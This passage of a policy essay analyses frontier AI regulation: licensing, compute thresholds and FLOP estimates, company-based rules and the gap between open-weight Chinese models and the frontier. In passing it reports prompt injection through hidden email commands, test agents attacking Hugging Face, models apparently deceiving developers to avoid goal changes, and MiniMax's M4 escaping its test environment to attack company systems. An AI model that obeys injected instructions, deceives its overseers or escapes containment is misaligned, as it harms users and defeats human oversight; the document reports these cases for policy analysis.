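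The evidence on biology is less alarming. Anderljung and colleagues wanted regulators to call an ability dangerous only if access to the model made the risk significantly higher than it would be without the model. Randomised trials are well suited to measuring that difference because they assign access by chance. One such trial, with novices in a biology laboratory and models from mid-2025, found no significant effect.

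That result should lower estimates of how much those models helped beginners with practical work. Someone can know the right procedure and still be unable to carry it out at a bench. But the trial cannot show what models released in 2026 would add, and a statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that there was no effect. The trial also studied novices, and a trained biologist might benefit more or less than they did. The first premise has grown stronger for hacking since 2023, but the trial gives no comparable support for biological weapons.

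### When safety depends on the context

Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. Attackers can also hide instructions in material that a model reads. An email assistant, for example, might follow a command hidden in an incoming message and send its owner's private data to a stranger. Anderljung and colleagues called reliable control of powerful models "a largely unsolved technical problem".

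Better training would not remove every difficulty, because the same output can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. For example, a request for a polite message telling people to confirm their account details looks the same to a model whether it comes from a bank employee or someone planning a fraud.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor built a wider objection on this point in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argued that trying to ensure safety through the model alone is unlikely to work, because the model often lacks the information needed to recognise misuse. They compared building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad purposes. In the bank example, an email provider that sees one sender contact 50,000 strangers is better placed than the model to detect fraud.

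Narayanan and Kapoor thus accept something close to the second premise but conclude that if a developer cannot prevent misuse, a law requiring it to do so may achieve little beyond a false sense of security.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or the setting where people use it. This seems right, and the best place for a measure depends on the danger. A model that refused to write business emails would deny help to millions of honest people. Few people have a legitimate need for detailed help with making a pathogen more dangerous, so refusing those requests does much less harm. Other defences still matter in that case, and the July paper also called for companies that make DNA to order to screen requests for dangerous sequences.

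The Hugging Face incident doesn't fit either side's usual examples, because there was no malicious customer whose intentions a model might have misread. The failure involved the agents' behaviour, the barriers around them and the company's monitoring, so testing the model alone would not have been enough. The incident suggests that a regulator should look at how a developer runs its models as well as what the models can do.

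### A few developers and many eventual users

The third and fourth premises are in tension. If abilities spread quickly, a rule that binds only a few leading developers will soon fail to cover most of the people who have those abilities.

Anderljung and colleagues gave two examples of how AI abilities spread. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week people had posted them publicly. The next month, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 on fine-tuning LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. Later research weakened the second example by finding that models trained this way did not match the abilities of the larger models they imitated. How fast the best models' abilities spread today depends largely on open-weight developers, many of them Chinese.

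"Frontier AI Regulation", published in July 2023, acknowledges that its plan depends on frontier models remaining expensive to train. If millions of people could train one, the paper argues, governments should put more effort into regulating uses and protecting society against attacks. Until then, delaying the spread of dangerous abilities can still be valuable. Security researchers often keep a software flaw secret until the company responsible has had time to fix it, and rules on the first developer to reach a dangerous ability could similarly give hospitals, banks and laboratories time to prepare.

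Dean Ball, a researcher at the Mercatus Center, made much the same case, though he was more sceptical of government regulation. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argued that rules at the frontier would give officials a "preview" of abilities that many more people would soon have. He estimated that anything a model could do at high cost would become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. On that estimate, officials would have only a short time to act on the preview.

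The fourth premise has held up fairly well. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) named eight companies as examples of frontier developers in March 2025, and Sexton counted seven in May 2026. A regulator can deal with that many companies. But three of the eight were Chinese, so no American or European authority could control how they train their models.

Anderljung and colleagues anticipated part of this problem when they considered companies that might move abroad to avoid regulation. They suggested applying the rules to any model that people in a country can use, since a foreign company would still want customers there. This could protect consumers in that country, but it would not stop a criminal elsewhere from using the same model against them.

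### What laws on uses leave out

One reply to the fifth premise is that fraud, hacking and making biological weapons are already crimes. Ball agrees that punishment should remain the main response to illegal uses of AI, but he thinks it is unfair to leave the whole burden to the police. If criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day, the police would have 10,000 cases to investigate, while the developer might have no duty to make the next day's frauds harder.

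He also argues that laws on how AI is used can be more burdensome than they first appear. Many require every business that adopts AI in a sensitive area to assess the risks beforehand. A rule for a handful of developers would impose no requirements on thousands of such businesses.

Tort law lets people sue whoever wrongfully harmed them, and Ball thinks some form of this liability almost certainly applies to AI developers already, without special rules. That may be enough for ordinary losses, but Anderljung and colleagues were concerned with harms so serious that remedies after the event would be insufficient. A company may be unable to compensate the victims of a pandemic, and compensation would not undo the deaths.

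The fifth premise is now partly out of date as a description of the law, because the EU has had binding rules for general-purpose models themselves since August 2025. Those rules filled a gap of the kind the original argument described, so they don't count against it.

### Objections to licensing

Someone can accept all five premises and still reject licences. Narayanan and Kapoor opposed licensing in June 2023, a month before the July paper, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They rejected treating AI like nuclear weapons and letting only approved organisations build the best models. They thought such a policy would be impossible to enforce, would harm competition and could make the risks worse.

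The complaints that such a law would restrict competition and that it would be unenforceable could both be true if honest start-ups obeyed it while criminals and foreign governments ignored it. The law could still be useful if it reduced the number of groups with access to a dangerous model from thousands to a few dozen, because the police would have fewer to watch.

Altman had asked Congress for an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* criticised this limit on the grounds that licensing only the most powerful models would be especially inadequate oversight. That criticism is a reason to have other laws too. Anderljung and colleagues agreed that existing systems needed urgent attention and presented their plan as one part of a wider policy.

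The comparison with medicines has its own problems. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) points to the difficulty of defining the product that needs approval. A drug is a fixed substance that its manufacturer tests before selling. AI companies change their models constantly, with small updates almost weekly by Ball's account, so a licence might soon refer to something that no longer exists. The paper also points to deep uncertainty, in which people cannot assign sensible probabilities to the possible outcomes. A drug trial can count heart attacks in two groups of patients, but there is no equivalent trial for a catastrophe that has never happened.

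Officials would also have to decide what to test for. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that turning a phrase such as "dangerous capabilities" into a test involves value judgements and is sometimes technically impossible. It favoured outside audits under government oversight and reports of harmful incidents, which would let officials learn about the risks without a large new bureaucracy. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha and colleagues, 2024), a law review article that examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, also cautioned against rushing into heavy regulation.

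American constitutional law would complicate licensing but probably not prevent it. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the First Amendment's protection of free speech may extend in part to a model's algorithms or outputs without ruling out regulation. A licensing law would also have to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because the government must follow fair procedures before taking that interest away. This could matter a great deal to a company that failed to get a licence after spending $100 million on training.

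These objections are much stronger against licences than against reporting and testing requirements. A regulator that requires a company to disclose test results can learn from a badly chosen test and replace it. If a licence depends on the same test, the mistake may keep a useful model off the market or allow a dangerous one onto it. The case for treating frontier models separately therefore doesn't settle how strictly to regulate them.

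### Broad principles and detailed rules

Regulators who don't yet know which safety measures work have reason to avoid writing specific ones into law. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between a principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", and a rule that tells developers to follow a particular testing procedure. Rules are clearer and easier to enforce, but they can become outdated and encourage superficial compliance. Principles adapt better but leave companies less sure what the law requires.

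They recommended that governments start mostly with principles, oversee companies closely, and add more rules as knowledge improves. A developer might have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that its system is safe enough. Officials would accept the argument or demand changes. Some officials might work permanently in the companies' offices.

Schuett and colleagues state several assumptions behind this approach. The most important is that officials can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can design them. That is plausible, since an inspector can find a flaw in a bridge without being able to design the bridge. But a regulator with too few experts might accept a weak safety case because nobody there could see what was missing. Schuett and colleagues therefore call for governments to build expertise urgently. They also note that American nuclear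 regulation developed in the opposite direction, from concrete rules towards principles.

The California report proposed a lighter approach under the motto "trust but verify". Bommasani and colleagues recommended that companies publish more about their testing and security, that the law protect whistleblowers and independent researchers who examine models, and that there be a system for reporting harm after release. These measures correspond to the second building block of the 2023 proposal, which was information for regulators and the public, but they do not include its licences.

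### Ball's private regulators

Ball accepted the need for a special regime for frontier AI but did not want a single government agency to run it. He feared that teachers, doctors, lawyers and other professionals whose work AI might replace would lobby such an agency to slow the technology down. He also doubted that government would adopt new technology quickly enough or fund the agency adequately.

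Under his plan, a public commission would license several private regulators. Each would write its own safety standards, and an AI company could choose a regulator or stay out. The regulator would audit its members every year and certify those that met its standards. In return, members would gain a "safe harbour", meaning that victims could not sue them in tort for harm caused by customers who misused their models. A company would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully.

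He defended the safe harbour by comparing AI with other basic services. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and nobody expects an electricity supplier to pay for crimes committed with its power. The analogy is good for a chatbot that corrects the spelling in a fraudulent letter, but less convincing for a model that supplies expertise the criminal lacked, because telephone and electricity companies don't provide that expertise.

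Competition between regulators could produce better methods of oversight, but it could also reward the most lenient. To deter leniency, Ball proposed that the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, which would remove the safe harbour from all its members at once. Each company would then have a reason to avoid a regulator with careless members. However, if one regulator certified most of the leading companies, the commission might hesitate to revoke its licence.

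The plan is also voluntary, and a developer that doesn't expect to lose a lawsuit has little reason to join, however dangerous its models may be. Ball suggested that lawmakers could limit the safe harbour, for instance to incidents causing less than $500 million in property damage, but weaker protection might attract fewer companies.

The safe harbour would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models. Ball thought a company could and probably should be liable if, for example, its model escaped from a secure test and started defrauding strangers. His plan would have given OpenAI no special protection for an attack by its own test agents on Hugging Face.

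## Where to draw the line: computing power, capability or company size

Every scheme for regulating frontier AI, from a licence to Ball's safe harbour, needs a test for which companies it covers. A company needs to know whether it is covered before it starts training, because some duties, such as guarding the weights against theft, begin before the model is finished. An inspector applying the test a year later should be able to reach the same answer.

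Lawmakers could draw the line by the compute used to train a model, the model's capabilities, or the size of the company that built it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that lawmakers care most about risk, which is very hard to measure. Capabilities are somewhat easier to measure but are only a rough guide to risk, and training compute is easier still but only a rough guide to capabilities. A test that is easy to apply and gives certain results will therefore tend to track risk poorly. A company just above the line also has a reason to evade the rules by getting below it.

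### Counting the operations

The usual rule of thumb for training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The six is roughly how many operations the computers perform per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. For these models, the formula counts only the "active" parameters, those that process a given token. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about

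6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold and a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold in American state laws. Mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, well above the EU threshold.

GLM-5, which Zhipu AI released with open weights in February 2026, has 40 billion active parameters and trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, according to its developer:

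6 × (4 × 10^10) × (2.85 × 10^13) ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

It also falls below both lines. The table adds estimates by Epoch AI for four other models.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| GLM-5 | 6.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Yes | Probably not |
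| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

When a developer publishes too little to calculate a model's compute directly, Epoch AI often infers it from the model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large would be enough to move GPT-4.5 across the 10^26 line. OpenAI can calculate the figure directly, but outsiders would need its records or those of whoever supplied the chips.

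*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) shows how hardware use could be used to check the size of a training run. One Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. A training run of 10^26 operations would therefore take about 53,000 of these chips ten weeks, and longer in practice because chips rarely reach full speed. A cloud company can count the chips and the weeks without seeing the model's design or training data.

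The harder problem is deciding which operations count. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that there is no agreed standard. Most estimates include only the final pretraining run, while the EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask whether repeated operations count twice when a run crashes and restarts from an earlier saved copy, and whether a failed experiment on the model counts if it added no ability. Lawyers could answer each question, but two American states might answer differently, and a model could then be covered in one and exempt in the other.

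Heim and Koessler recommended counting pretraining alone. They wrote that fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute and that outside developers often did it repeatedly on the same model. That was sensible in 2024, but a year later Ball and Ramakrishnan reported estimates that post-training, the work done after pretraining, took 10 to 20 per cent of total compute. The EU's broader count is more work for companies but now looks like the better choice.

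### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler treat compute as an indirect indicator of risk, not a measure of it, because more compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to mean greater risk. Each connection is imperfect, and the weaknesses accumulate. If each correlation were 0.8, for instance, and nothing else linked the steps, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8^3, or about 0.5.

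They therefore want governments to use a compute threshold only as an "initial filter". A company whose model crosses the threshold would notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needed. The company could drop precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. Environmental regulators in the United States similarly check first whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carry out a full risk assessment only if it does.

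Compute suits this limited role because a developer can estimate it before training and cannot easily evade a compute threshold. A developer that uses less compute for a given design usually gets a weaker model, whereas it might lower its score on a particular capability test without making the model much less useful. The threshold also spares most small firms. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the hardware for a final training run would cost about $70 million at 10^26 operations and $7 million at 10^25, excluding staff and earlier experiments.

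In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker called the compute thresholds of the time "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. She also thought policymakers overestimated how well anyone could predict which abilities would appear at a given scale. No model then in use met the 10^26 threshold in Biden's executive order, which she took as a sign that officials cared more about hypothetical future models than about harm from existing ones.

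Hooker led the research lab at Cohere, an AI company. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer based on her essay, asked for thresholds that change over time, additional ways of choosing models for scrutiny, and clearer rules for counting operations. Heim and Koessler would accept much of this. Their main reply to Hooker was that she had paid too little attention to the purpose of thresholds.

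Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what happens to a company that crosses the line. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute and cost thresholds for duties such as registering a model with the government, where a mistake means that some company does unnecessary paperwork. If crossing the line barred a company from releasing its model, the same mistake could waste tens of millions of dollars. Hooker's criticism is persuasive against thresholds that block a release, but much less so against those that only require registration.

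### How the line ages

The 10^26 threshold still covered very few models in February 2025, when xAI's Grok 3 became the first known model to pass it. That May, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast that about 30 notable models would have passed it by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Those numbers would fall to about 10 and 61 if investment in training stalled, and could rise to 80 and 528 if it boomed.

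These forecasts leave out models that are not well known or influential, and they count several versions built on one pretraining run as a single model. A law that counted each version separately would cover more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* predicts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI had found 33 by mid-2025 and could not rule out another 22.

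Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. *The role of compute thresholds* cites research which found that improved algorithms were worth a doubling of compute about every nine months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 5 × 10^25 in nine months and 10^25 in about two and a half years. GLM-5 is far more capable than the original GPT-4, although its pretraining used about a third as much compute as GPT-4's training.

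Whether officials should lower or raise the threshold depends on whether "frontier" means dangerous or most advanced. Over those two and a half years, they would have to lower it from 10^26 to 10^25 to keep covering models with the same dangerous ability, but raise it to about 4.5 × 10^27 to cover only the few largest models. The higher figure, roughly 450 times the lower one, assumes that the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's main forecast.

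Heim and Koessler argue that officials might raise the threshold after learning that the models it covers are harmless, or lower it if more criminals start using AI or society's defences prove weak.

Changing the threshold can also be slow. If Congress sets it in a statute, it stays there until Congress amends it. An American agency can revise its own rules more easily, but it usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments and answer them, which takes several months to several years. *Legal Considerations* reports that the measure used for supercomputers itself eventually became obsolete, and that for several years the export controls were ineffective at best.

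Courts may also now be less willing to accept an agency's definition. In 2011 a federal court let the Department of Energy treat motors of up to three horsepower as "small electric motors", over manufacturers' objections, because the law was ambiguous and the department's reading was reasonable. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended this kind of deference. A judge would now decide which reading of "small" was better, and might do the same with "frontier" unless Congress had clearly authorised an agency to define it.

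### Models that the count gets wrong

Distillation can produce a capable model well below the threshold. Suppose a developer has a model with 400 billion parameters, which took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and uses it to generate a trillion tokens of text. The developer then trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, including that text. Training the small model takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating the text takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token, because the large model is not being trained. Even if both count, as they would in the EU, the total is only 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

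The small distilled model would cross the threshold of 10^25 operations only if the regulator also counted the compute used to train the large one. That seems fair when a company deliberately copies its own best model. But much of the text on the internet now comes from chatbots, and a rule that counted the compute behind all of them would cover almost everybody who trains on that text. The law firm Fenwick, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, points out that the EU could still classify a distilled model by its capabilities. Starting from somebody else's published model is a cheaper way to stay below a threshold, because fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original pretraining compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

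Reasoning models cause a different problem. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. The same model generally does better when it has more time and computing power for each question. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, OpenAI's smaller o3-mini matched o1 in mathematics and coding, yet Epoch AI thinks o3-mini probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train.

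The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown compared extra thinking time to making algorithms 100,000 times more efficient, but *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) doubts that a model at GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times as much compute when answering. A smaller improvement may still be enough for a model below the threshold to match one above it.

Regulators could add the compute used for answers to the total, but a popular chatbot may use far more compute answering millions of users than it used in training. A weak model with many users would then cross the line, while a strong one a company kept for its own researchers might not. Counting only the compute for a single answer would avoid this, but then the model's legal status would depend on how somebody ran it. Training compute was a more convenient measure while model size was the main source of progress. As *Governing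 AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains, regulators could follow who was acquiring scarce chips and energy, and roughly predict how much better the next model would be.

GPT-5 was OpenAI's best model when it was released in August 2025, but it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). This makes it an awkward case for a compute threshold. Earlier GPT models had each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, its pretraining would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

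Epoch AI said GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because new reasoning methods let developers cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer spending $2 million on post-training could now match an earlier model's performance with $20 million of pretraining instead of $200 million. OpenAI could have applied the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time and experiments while competitors were catching up. If Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 is about right, GPT-5 was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, although Grok 3 had passed that threshold six months earlier.

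Heim and Koessler had expected improvements after pretraining to help, but not enough for a model to match others pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute. They were not far wrong, since a tenfold reduction in compute is only one order of magnitude. But the American threshold is ten times the European one, so a reduction of that size is large enough to matter in law. Epoch AI expected GPT-5 to be an exception and predicted, a year before GPT-6 appeared, that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

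A general compute threshold is almost useless for narrow biology models. Epoch AI looked for biology models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and found none. Heim and Koessler wrote that specialised tools, such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold 2, take about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models. A separate, lower threshold, like the one in Biden's order, can cover them, but many developers could then cross it. There is also little evidence that a biology tool becomes more dangerous as its training compute grows, because the quality of its data matters more. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold made sense for these tools.

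### Why capability tests are hard to write into law

All these cases seem to call for a test of what a model can do. Such a test would cover a distilled model that can plan a cyberattack, however little compute it took to train, and better algorithms would not make the test obsolete. An early version of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, tried to combine compute and capability tests. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any others that developers could expect to perform as well as such a model would have in 2024.

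Most capability tests require a finished model, so they come too late for duties that apply during training. The results also depend on how hard the testers try. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute, so a model that fails a hacking test on its own might pass with better instructions and tools. A statute would have to specify the tools, and developers would soon invent new ones. Standard tests also go out of date as models improve.

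Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a capability test would give companies a reason not to look for danger. If a company has special duties only once it knows that its model can deceive people, its lawyers may prefer that nobody checks, yet the public depends heavily on these companies for information about the risks. Experts also disagree about which results should worry them. In some experiments, models appeared to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, but it is unclear whether they would do so in ordinary use. Ball and Ramakrishnan see helping to answer such questions as a main purpose of regulation, so they think a law should not require the answers before it applies.

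Regulators could cover unfamiliar AI models without first measuring their danger, as American law does with chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have manufactured in the United States, and any substance not on the list counts as new and needs the agency's permission. *Legal Considerations* discusses a similar approach to AI, under which a model would leave the frontier category once officials understood it. This would be harder than with chemicals, whose molecules are the same whoever makes them. Every training run produces a somewhat different model, so officials would have to decide which differences mattered.

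Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models, to define frontier AI by dangerous capabilities and update the definition regularly. Government testers could look for dangers that a company would rather not find. The executive order of June 2026 uses a classified test of cyber capability. But someone still has to decide which models to test, and training compute is one of the few facts available early enough to help. Capability tests therefore work better after a compute filter than in place of one.

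### Regulating the company

Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan would rather apply the law to companies. In their example, a developer would be covered if it had spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. The exact figure matters less to them than the principle of regulating companies. Frontier companies change more slowly than their models, and legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods.

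OpenAI would have been far above that line however GPT-5 was trained. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. The company's small reasoning models and distilled models would be covered too, because coverage would no longer depend on how much compute each model had used.

Basing the rules on the company also covers dangers that don't come from any one model. A foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm, an employee might sabotage safety systems, or hundreds of small models might together do something that none could do alone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of a company's internal test, the kind of activity Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted the law to cover. They compare AI developers to banks because a bank's mistakes can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug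 that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does later.

Reporting could also become simpler. A law that regulates models must define when a modified model counts as a new one, which is difficult when companies change their models constantly. A law that regulates companies could instead require each developer to report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found, and to report important decisions in between.

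Companies might split their research among subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with this, because banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and because so few companies are at the frontier that the split would be obvious. A large technology company would also have to separate its spending on "advanced" AI from the rest. Accountants would have to interpret the proposed definition, which refers to models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", so a spending threshold does not entirely avoid the problem of defining an advanced model.

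The choice of financial measure also matters. A start-up that spends $2 billion of its investors' money and sells nothing would meet a threshold based on research spending, but not the annual revenue threshold that American states use for large frontier developers. Some laws could combine tests, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, by placing duties on any company that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and spends at least a certain amount each year.

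No spending test would cover a small laboratory with a dangerous biology model, or a cheap general-purpose model that matches last year's best. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that models well behind the frontier could one day help many people make biological weapons, and they admit they have no very good answer. Strict limits on who may have such models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close cooperation between countries. They are more confident about strengthening critical infrastructure against attack, probably with the help of frontier models.

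## Open-weight and Chinese models close to the frontier

A law on frontier AI works best if regulators can identify the few companies that build such models and make them block a customer or withdraw a model that proves dangerous. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, points out that the developer also cannot watch for misuse, ban users or repair weak safeguards. If the developer is in China, officials in Washington or Brussels also have no say in how it trains its models.

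Both problems now arise together, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

### DeepSeek's two releases

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, which it had trained using about a third of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. In January 2025 it published the weights of R1, a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI's research list *Open-weight models* describes R1 as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

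R1 came only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used a test of machine-learning tasks and found that R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model but did not fully catch up with the closed ones. On the same test, open models had needed more than a year to match GPT-4.

The 2023 case for frontier regulation assumed that high costs would keep powerful models in a few hands, and the releases made that harder to argue. Supporters of strict rules for American companies now had to explain what those rules would achieve if a Chinese company gave away a model nearly as good. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warned that once strong models could run on local hardware, nobody could detect their misuse for weapons of mass destruction or enforce safeguards. But building such a weapon also requires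 materials and equipment, which governments can still monitor.

Downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000 per cent between January and September 2025, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In his AI Action Plan, President Trump told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models, to evaluate frontier models from China, so American officials began measuring models they could not regulate. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many people in Washington are still in the "DeepSeek shock". People continue to suspect that tests are missing something when they place Chinese models months behind.

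### The leading open models in late 2026

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It ranked third on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

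The Chinese models have since lost ground. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 points on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 65, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. Artificial Analysis had revised its method in the meantime, which explains part of the change. Moonshot has published the full weights of K3.1 Pro too, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

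On 3 December the Shanghai company MiniMax announced M4, a model designed to run on Chinese chips. Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026) reports that MiniMax claims M4 matches the best open models on most tasks but admits it is well behind the best models outside China. During development, M4 chained several software flaws, escaped from its test environment and attacked the company's own systems. MiniMax reduced the public version's hacking abilities and plans to publish the weights only after internal and outside safety reviews.

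American policy may be widening the gap between American and Chinese models. In November the Trump administration restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). American developers have also made their models harder to distil. US officials accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models, which several of those companies deny. Tom's Hardware reported an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months, from between three and six.

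### Measuring the gap

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the frontier on average since January. It measures models with a single score that combines results from many tests. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. The gap was the time between the two dates.

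The word "significantly" makes this test lenient. The researchers recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When they required the open model to have a higher score, the gap grew to six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Kimi fails the strict test, but a model this close behind can still count as having caught up on the lenient one.

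Epoch AI gave two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus on raising scores on public ones, and the leading developers of closed models do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison of public and private tests, found that public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two, though its data were imperfect.

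A correction of that size would turn Epoch AI's four months into nearly eight, which is about what CAISI found when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI used nine sets of tasks in five fields, including some that were not public, and a statistical method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

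On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 was level with American models only two months older, but CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months older. CAISI has an interest in finding American models ahead, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary greeted its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025 by declaring that "American AI dominates". But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and Epoch AI also found that open models were behind.

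CAISI's other evaluations show how much releases differ. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it appeared in November 2025, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in its first month as DeepSeek's R1 had. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, from the company formerly called Zhipu AI, was about six months behind the frontier overall but only about four months behind in hacking.

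AISI found a similar gap in hacking ability. It tested models on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated computer networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025.

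AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had only a few such simulations. The simulated networks also lacked the active defenders and security tools of a well-protected company. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It warned against applying the result to abilities other than hacking, and it could not tell whether open models would repeat the large improvement that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026.

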